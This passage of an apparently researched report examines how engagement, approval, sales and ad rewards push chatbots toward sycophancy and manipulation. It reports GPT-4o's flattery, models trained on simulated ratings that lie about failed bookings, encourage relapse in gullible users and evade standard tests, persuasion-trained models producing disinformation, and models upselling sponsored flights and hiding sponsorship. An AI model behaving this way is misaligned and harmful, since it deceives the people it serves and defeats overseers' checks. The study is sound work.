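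The favourable A/B results and the angry response may be consistent. A compliment can be pleasant in a single conversation but look absurd once people compare their conversations online, and the people who posted complaints were not a random sample of users. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which might help detect flattery that users grow tired of but would not detect flattery they continue to enjoy.

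### How release tests select for retention

Release decisions are part of the training target, so HH could have won its A/B test even if no reward in its training had measured whether users return. A company that releases the version with the best retention also selects for any behavior that helps retention. This may include correct or quick answers, but also praise, a tempting question at the end of each reply, or a reluctance to admit ignorance because doing so might send the user to a competitor.

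Some simple statistics give a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose a company has five finalists, whose return rates vary around an average in the familiar bell-shaped pattern. The best of the five will, on average, lie about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation is a measure of how far values typically spread.) If flattery and return rates follow this pattern jointly with a correlation of 0.5, the expected flattery of the winner is:

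0.5 × 1.16 ≈ 0.58 standard deviations above the average finalist

Selecting models by return rate can make them more flattering even if nobody measures flattery. If the next set of candidates starts from the winner and varies by the same amount, the effect accumulates, and after five rounds the model would be about 2.9 standard deviations more flattering than at the start. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. However, the correlation of 0.5 between flattery and return rates is invented, and nobody outside the company knows the real one. If there were no correlation, this kind of selection would not increase flattery.

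Release tests also influence a model much less than training does. A choice among five candidates conveys at most about 2.3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, so five such choices convey fewer than 12 bits. One user's choice between two answers can convey up to one bit, and OpenAI collected millions of those choices. An A/B test can select the most flattering candidate but cannot train it to flatter in particular situations. With HH, the two influences probably worked together, because rewarding thumbs-up clicks made agreeable candidates more likely and the A/B test favoured the candidate that users liked most.

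After the April failure, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. These changes should eliminate the worst candidates. Among the versions that pass, OpenAI may still choose the one with the best return rate, along with any flattery in it that the new tests cannot detect.

### Error or policy

OpenAI describes the episode as a mistake in weighting and testing. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, it withdrew the update within days, and its reputation suffered. Even a company that wanted a flattering model would probably not have wanted flattery so obvious that users ridiculed it. The problem was at least partly a faulty proxy, since the thumbs-up reward and the A/B test both favoured behaviour the company had told its model to avoid.

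The lack of a suitable test is harder to explain as a purely technical failure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher had identified the risk of sycophancy in 2021 and that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this work part of its release process. Its researchers knew how to measure at least part of the problem, but the company had put more effort into measuring whether users returned.

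Some employees had seen the danger much earlier. In 2020 OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger later told the *Times* that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her warning shows that the company had discussed dependence, but not that the managers who approved HH expected that version to cause harm.

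When OpenAI went back to GG, Altman had already acknowledged that recent versions were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG to preserve the improvements in mathematics, science and coding that had come with the March update. The reported reason for tolerating the flattery was not engagement. Because OpenAI already knew about the fault, a better measure of sycophancy would not have removed it by itself.

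In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and tried to retire GPT-4o at the same time. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Many users disliked it, said it was cold, and felt they had lost a friend. According to To Vima, the backlash led OpenAI to quickly restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. This supports OpenAI's claim that users want warmth and that the company doesn't just impose it on them. It also shows how user approval can discourage a correction, since a company that makes its chatbot more candid may hear first from people who preferred the old version, while those who benefit may never notice.

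By October OpenAI was offering a choice of personalities, including "candid" and "friendly". Altman said the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems. That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told the *Times* he had written that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

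Altman issued a "code red" memo on 1 December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he wanted staff to improve ChatGPT and delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising. *OpenAI's Altman declares 'code red' to better ChatGPT* (Jin, 2025) reported that the improvements were to include speed and more personalisation. The later article by Schechner and colleagues quotes his instruction to improve the chatbot through "better use of user signals". They write that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of such signals and could now benefit from the increase in use.

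The memo is evidence of a divergent goal only if relying on user signals would again make the advice worse. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, concludes that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if its models became more sycophantic. The parts of the memo he quotes do not establish this. Altman wrote that the company should top rankings such as LM Arena, and he could have hoped to do that with better answers. An OpenAI spokeswoman, quoted on Low's blog, said the company balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing. OpenAI also says it has adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, but it has not published figures that outsiders could use to check this.

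The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction. If the description is accurate, some people at OpenAI wanted the chatbot to take up time users might otherwise spend with other people. A strategy paper can influence what a company builds, but it does not set a reward, and the people who chose the weights for HH may never have read this one.

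OpenAI did face pressure to grow. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that cancelled subscriptions remained a problem. Such targets help explain why OpenAI could give a favourable A/B result more weight than the doubts of a few experts, but they cannot show that a company without investors would have given it less.

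To separate these explanations, an outsider would need the reward weights for HH and the other finalists, and the full results of the A/B test. Retraining the same model with return rates playing no part in the decisions would be even better. Researchers can do this on a small scale, but nobody has reported doing it for GPT-4o. The interviews and posts can establish that managers tracked return rates, that some staff had raised concerns, and that user approval decided the release, but not how much less flattering the model would have been if OpenAI had had different goals.

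In April 2025, OpenAI's managers could say they had misunderstood what users' approval measured. By December they knew that relying heavily on it had produced a sycophantic model, and they chose to rely on it more, with safeguards they considered adequate. If sycophancy returned, ignorance would be a much less convincing explanation than it was in April.

### Reported harms and the retirement of GPT-4o

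The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Families and users have sued OpenAI, some of whom allege that it put engagement ahead of safety. In early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits involving users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed another person. A lawyer for some of the plaintiffs claims that OpenAI knew its chatbot was killing people. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it continues to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

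Individual cases can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but seldom whether the person would have become ill without it. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people in any population as large as ChatGPT's user base will have symptoms of psychosis or mania, so the first figure does not measure harm caused by the chatbot. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that the company may still be understating the risk. They said that people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable to constant validation, and that studies suggest such people could make up 5% to 15% of the population.

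OpenAI had also studied the question with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In late 2024 they surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or unwell may have used the chatbot more. Either way, rising usage is not a reliable sign that users are doing well.

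Other people credit GPT-4o with helping them. One man told the *Journal* that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. More than 20,000 people signed petitions after OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reported complaints that extra safeguards in the newer GPT-5.2 discouraged the kinds of relationships people had formed with GPT-4o.

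The company said publicly that it retired the model because few people still used it, only 0.1% of users a day. *Fortune* estimated this at about 100,000 people, and the *Journal* at possibly hundreds of thousands. The figure probably understates how many people liked the model, since only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat.

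OpenAI gave another reason internally. People briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer alternatives. If this is right, the company did eventually withdraw the model because it might hurt some customers, even though others loved it. But by then most users had moved on, the commercial cost was small and lawsuits were mounting, so the decision is only modest evidence of how OpenAI would choose between safety and a popular product. The *Journal*'s owner, News Corp, has a content-licensing agreement with OpenAI.

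### How newer models compare

OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Newer company figures, reported by the *Journal* on 10 October 2026 and summarised by Digital Trends, cover long simulated conversations about self-harm. Recent models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped design another test, which checks whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. It also covers everyday advice about relationships and stress, where excessive agreement can do harm without causing a crisis.

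A rise in policy compliance from 86% to 99% cuts the failure rate from 14% to 1%, but even a 1% rate adds up in long conversations. If each response had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, a 100-response conversation would have a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. Real failures may cluster in a few conversations, and many may be minor, so this calculation does not estimate how many users are at risk. Outside tests are particularly valuable because OpenAI both wrote the policies and reported the scores.

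Those tests have found improvements too. In October 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to particular conditions, but could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The MIT laboratory that had worked on the earlier study also found GPT-5 much better in simulated mental health crises. The model still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, a problem that a company would not discover by tracking how often users return.

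Digital Trends mentions two further outside studies. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 performed substantially more safely than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These results support OpenAI's claim that its models have improved, but they cannot show whether the company gave user approval less weight or added safeguards against its worst effects.

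## Experiments that train models on approval, engagement, sales and votes

Researchers can train small models on rewards they choose and see how the models' behaviour changes, so they don't have to infer the reward from memos and interviews. The main difficulty is measuring harm. Tests on real users can show whether a reward brings people back to a product, but it would be unethical to train a chatbot to manipulate vulnerable people. The experiments that look for serious harm therefore use other language models to simulate users.

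### Engagement rewards at Chai Research

Chai Research runs an app where millions of daily users chat with bots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' behaviour to make a chatbot more engaging.

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the researchers had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversation data made its replies bland. They built reward models from the older and smaller GPT-2, using records of what users did after each reply. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a new one, and a third predicted whether both would happen.

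The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N selection, leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged, which limits its effect. If a chatbot writes a manipulative reply 1% of the time, at least one of four candidates will be manipulative about 3.9% of the time, so users cannot see a manipulative reply more often than that. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit because it can make a rare kind of reply the usual one.

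Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of the three reward models or with none, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
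| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward for keeping people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Conversation length was therefore a poor proxy even for what the company wanted, since Irvine and colleagues say commercial operators often try to maximise retention. They also consider engagement and entertainment the critical qualities of a social chatbot, so by their standard a reward for engagement was close to correct.

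Chai's researchers did not measure whether the people who stayed were better off. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a longer session can come with either a gain or a loss in the user's welfare, and Chai's data do not distinguish between the two. The paper's abstract also claims an increase of up to 70% in conversation length, while the largest increase in its results is about 54%, and a few results have an "X" in place of a number.

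Users' explicit ratings were less useful to the company than their behaviour. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the messages they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. A company that wants longer conversations therefore has a reason to ignore ratings and train on behaviour.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far engagement and user satisfaction can diverge in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets this algorithm would have shown them. The researchers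 also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and rated whether they wanted to see more like each one.

People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological list's political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. After reading the algorithm's political tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents.

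Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so it was working by the company's measure even while it showed people political tweets they said they wanted less. Even the researchers did not foresee the harm. They had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because companies test their algorithms for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

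Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person had said they wanted, which reduced anger and partisanship. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Ranking by what people say they want may fix one problem with ranking by engagement but leave them with a feed of views they already hold. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced attacks on opponents without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

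The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study covered only one point in time. Its main limit as evidence about chatbots is that a ranking algorithm can only choose among tweets people have already written, while a language model can write whatever earns the reward.

### Training on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already undergone safety training. Another copy of Llama played most of the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. In one setting they used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead, because Llama was not realistic enough.

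The researchers used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a training method that uses separate good and bad examples and does not need pairs of answers to the same request. This suits products where users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. In each round, the model held many conversations. The researchers then trained it on the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated this with the new version.

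They built four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings:

- In therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as gambling, drugs or violence, and gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them.
- In booking conversations, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see the error message.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
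- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their own opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid getting caught. In the booking conversations, admitting the error earned low ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to ask whether the trip was a good idea. In the advice conversations, it left out the dangers, and users became much more likely to take the harmful action. Agreement with users' political views was already high before this training and rose further, even for extreme views. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful when trained the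 same way.

The researchers built the users' weaknesses into the simulation, but the model learned on its own how to exploit them. It had no instruction to lie about flights. However, real booking tools usually work, and people who take up a harmful habit do not always enjoy it. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, and say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is.

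They did not test their models on real people, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. The closest evidence they cite from human subjects is a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about answers to lower-stakes factual and coding questions.

### How the models singled out susceptible users

Many people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction would prefer honest advice to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with "gameable" users, who rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and other users, who rewarded sound advice. Each conversation opened with notes from earlier sessions, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

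The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users and to give everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable. In one comparison, a recovering methamphetamine addict said he was too exhausted to work and was thinking of taking the drug again. A trained model told him to take it when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but encouraged him to stay clean when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

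Even such a small group can affect training if a cue distinguishes its members from other users. Suppose a harmful reply gains as many rating points from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else. The reply then raises the average reward only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the odds are 1 to 49, so the cue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. A note that calls the user gullible can easily be such a cue. Training strengthens whatever earns high ratings when the cue is present, so the model does not have to calculate any of this.

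The model can also learn to target users through a cue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers replaced the descriptions of gullibility with color preferences, so that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. It made more mistakes when both groups started with identical messages and it could tell them apart only by talking to them. In that case, about 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with the others.

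Further training of almost any kind can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the reward caused the harm. These results also help rule out a general loss of safety as the cause, because that would affect all users. A model that behaves well with people who like blue and badly with people who like red must have learned the difference from the ratings.

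Contractors who rate answers, such as those OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. A chatbot that learns from its own users, as ChatGPT has, may have information about them from a long conversation or stored memories. Personalisation, which companies promote as a benefit, adds to this information.

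Ordinary tests can easily miss targeted behaviour. If 2% of users were gameable, a tester who tried the chatbot on 20 randomly chosen users would have a 67% chance of meeting none of them. Standard test sets are even less likely to reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their models on existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which included quiz questions and requests for feedback on poems and arguments. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

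### Attempts to prevent the manipulation

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training to training on user feedback by mixing two public collections of safety examples into each round. In some runs, these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. They did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but they improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. A company that relied on those tests could wrongly conclude that the safety training had worked.

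They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of the filter: a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

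In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which still earned good ratings and was harder for the filter to detect. The researchers had told the filter that users could not see the error and that hiding it was deceptive, but this did not help much. Users would have discovered the original lie when they tried to travel, but those who decide against a trip may never learn that the tool had failed.

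Telling the model to question its own motives in a private scratchpad before replying did not solve the problem either. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though in one example it also wrote that it needed to validate the user's beliefs to keep him coming back. This is not reliable evidence of the model's motives, because the researchers used what they called a very extreme prompt to get detailed explanations, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

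### Training models to win customers, voters and readers

A business may care more about a sale than about a user's rating. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

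They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on them and chose one. The researchers then trained the model in one of two ways:

- **Rejection fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. The losing message is thrown away.
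- **Text feedback** does the same but also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience said about the two messages. The hope is that the model will learn which parts of a message worked. The researchers gave the two goals equal weight.

The trained models won slightly more than half of their contests against their untrained versions. They won 52.4% to 54.9% of the time in elections and 52.4% to 57.5% on social media. In sales, Llama won about 56% of the time, while Qwen barely improved, winning 50.1% after rejection fine-tuning and 50.5% after text feedback.

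El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in messages about 1,024 products, candidates or articles that had not appeared in training. The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
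| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

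The paper's best-known result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. Other relative increases represent very few messages. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that the abstract mentions is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, about three more sales pitches in 1,024.

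The abstract also combines results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from rejection fine-tuning with the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation from text feedback. Misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in the run that produced the sales gain. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5-point gain in win rate with more disinformation and more encouragement of unsafe behavior, come from a single run.

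Success and dishonesty did not always rise together. Llama became more successful on social media while its rate of disinformation fell. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose, but it gained almost no customers.

### How reliable the simulated markets are

El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience. They had described each member of the original audience with a short biography, and some members were odd stand-ins for customers and voters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They described members of the second audience only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the country. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language increased in every run. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

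The second set of runs also shows roughly how much the results vary by chance. The audience has no effect on an untrained model, so its rate of disinformation should be about the same in both sets. For Qwen's social media posts, the rate was 1.66% in the original runs and 2.70% in the new ones. After text feedback it was 4.79% in both, an increase of 189% over the first baseline and 77% over the second. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Llama's apparent improvement is more doubtful, because its untrained rate was 7.78% in one set and 5.86% in the other, while its rate after text feedback was about 5.6% in both. The paper's error margins do not include this variation, since they come from running the judge three times on each model's messages.

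The results also depend on the judge's definitions. It counted any number or statistic missing from the source as disinformation, so it would flag an accurate figure from elsewhere but miss a false claim without numbers. It identified populism by charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which a candidate may sincerely want to use. El and Zou checked the judge by hand on 20 examples of each kind of harm. It agreed with them on 18 of the 20 in each of four categories, but on only 16 for unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of the ten harmful examples.

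El and Zou also tested one result on people. In 925 choices between sales pitches, human participants preferred those from a trained Llama model 56.2% of the time, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. Only 38 people took part, and they judged 49 pairs of pitches, so the evidence is a little weaker than 925 independent choices would provide. The results still show that the training made pitches more appealing to humans. But the participants could not check the claims, whereas real customers can return a product or write a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might reduce the problem by penalising invented facts.

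El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the increase in harm could come from fine-tuning itself. Training another copy on messages picked at random, regardless of the audience's choice, would show how much. Williams and colleagues have stronger evidence that the reward caused the harm because they could compare results with users who could not be gamed, although their simulated users were less realistic.

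*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on persuasion alone could produce misaligned behaviour in models that had not been told to misbehave. It also found that suitable safeguards could reduce this behaviour.

### From an experiment to a company

El and Zou told models to write honest messages but rewarded them for popular ones, and in most runs the models wrote more content that the study's judge considered harmful. Williams and colleagues rewarded a model for good ratings, and it lied about flights. A commercial target can therefore cause harm that nobody asked for, not even the target's owner. We cannot tell from these experiments whether the cause is a faulty proxy or a divergent goal, because both would produce the same result.

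These experiments also cannot show that a particular company trained its chatbot this way, or that doing so harmed its users. Chai is the closest case, because it published its method. Williams and colleagues note that in 2023 a man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Chai's app, according to his widow. They think the published screenshots look consistent with their own models' behaviour and could have resulted from training for engagement. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the company was testing many versions of its chatbot, some without a reward model. To confirm it, an investigator would need to know which version the man was using and, if a reward model was choosing the replies, which three candidates it rejected each time.

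## Advertising and revenue: models with a sponsor to serve

Advertising gives a chatbot's owner a direct financial reason to influence particular answers. Advertisers pay for clicks or sales, so the owner may earn more when the chatbot recommends a sponsor's product, even if a rival's is cheaper or better.

### Advertising in chatbots by October 2026

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (16 January 2026) announced that the company would soon test ads. The test began in February. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reported that the ads appear only on the Free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States.

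OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising income at a rate of $1 billion a year in August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, while a Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask for a Table* that Google extended ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, its generated summaries of search results, in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. Google chooses these ads using both the search query and the generated answer, according to Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) in *Monetizing Intelligence*. Microsoft uses signals from conversations with its Copilot assistant to choose ads, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps.

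When the ad test began, OpenAI promised "answer independence" and said, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Microsoft also says that sponsored content should stay distinct from ordinary answers and should not influence them. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that infers what a user wants over several messages, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad. If this system is separate from the chatbot, OpenAI can reward it for revenue without also rewarding ChatGPT for it.

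Ads could still affect ChatGPT's training indirectly. Long conversations are expensive for OpenAI, but on a plan with ads, each extra message is a chance to show another ad. The company could therefore keep advertisers out of ChatGPT's answers and still profit from a version of the model that keeps people talking or turns more conversations towards shopping.

### Tests with a sponsored flight

Outsiders cannot inspect these companies' rewards, so researchers have tested how models behave when given a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families as assistants on a flight-booking site. In each trial, the system prompt named randomly chosen airlines as sponsors and encouraged, but did not require, the model to favour them. In the main test, the model had to recommend either a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable unsponsored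 one costing $500 to $700.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, the average rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 Next, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

This was one of seven conflicts of interest that Wu and colleagues described. They drew on American rules against deceptive advertising and on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, informative, relevant and clear.

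| Situation | Choice that favours the company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal products, one sponsored and dearer | Recommend the dearer one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to buy from another seller | Bring up the sponsor's product | Every model did so at least sometimes, and Grok 4.1 Fast in every trial |
| The model describes both products | Lie about the sponsor's product or praise it | No false facts found, but Grok 4.1 Fast favoured the sponsor in about 95% of descriptions |
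| The user may distrust a sponsored suggestion | Hide the sponsorship | 65% of the time on average |
| The sponsor's product has a flaw | Hide the flaw, here a high price | 21% of the time on average |
| The model can do the task itself | Advertise a service that does it | All tested models solved a maths problem, but most also advertised a study service |
| The sponsor's product is likely to harm the user | Recommend it anyway | Nine of ten models suggested payday lenders at least 60% of the time |

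How well a model protects users can vary with the situation. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday lender to a user in financial trouble, whereas GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning always did. But when Claude brought up a sponsored flight that the user had not asked for, it almost never revealed the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 often interrupted a booking to suggest the sponsor's flight, yet it never advertised a study service to a user with a maths problem.

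Wu and colleagues also told models whose interests to serve. Most moved in the intended direction, though often only part of the way. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed to act only in the customer's interest. A business could not rely on one line in the system prompt to protect its customers.

### Richer and poorer users

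Models recommended the expensive flight to apparently well-off users 64% of the time and to apparently poor users 49% of the time. They inferred wealth from details such as occupation. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, at 62 percentage points, while Claude 4.5 Opus hardly distinguished between the groups. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight to 74% of well-off users, but the paper gives its rate for poor users as 27% in one place and 0% in another.

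Wu and colleagues measure the cost of a ticket to a user as its price divided by the user's wealth. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. By this measure, a model that upsells only to rich users does less harm. But those users still get nothing for the extra money, and they have not agreed to pay more because of a job they mentioned in passing.

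To test whether the company's income also affected recommendations, the researchers varied the commission between 1% and 20% of the ticket price. Most models responded more consistently to the user's wealth than to the commission. This is some evidence against training to maximise income, since a model trained that way should recommend the sponsored flight more often as the commission rises. However, models that already recommended it nearly every time had little room to respond.

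Models sometimes recommended the expensive flight to users who could not afford it. They did so 21% of the time on average when users had enough money for only the cheaper flight, and 32% of the time when users could afford neither. In the latter case, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended it to poor users 93% of the time.

### The replication

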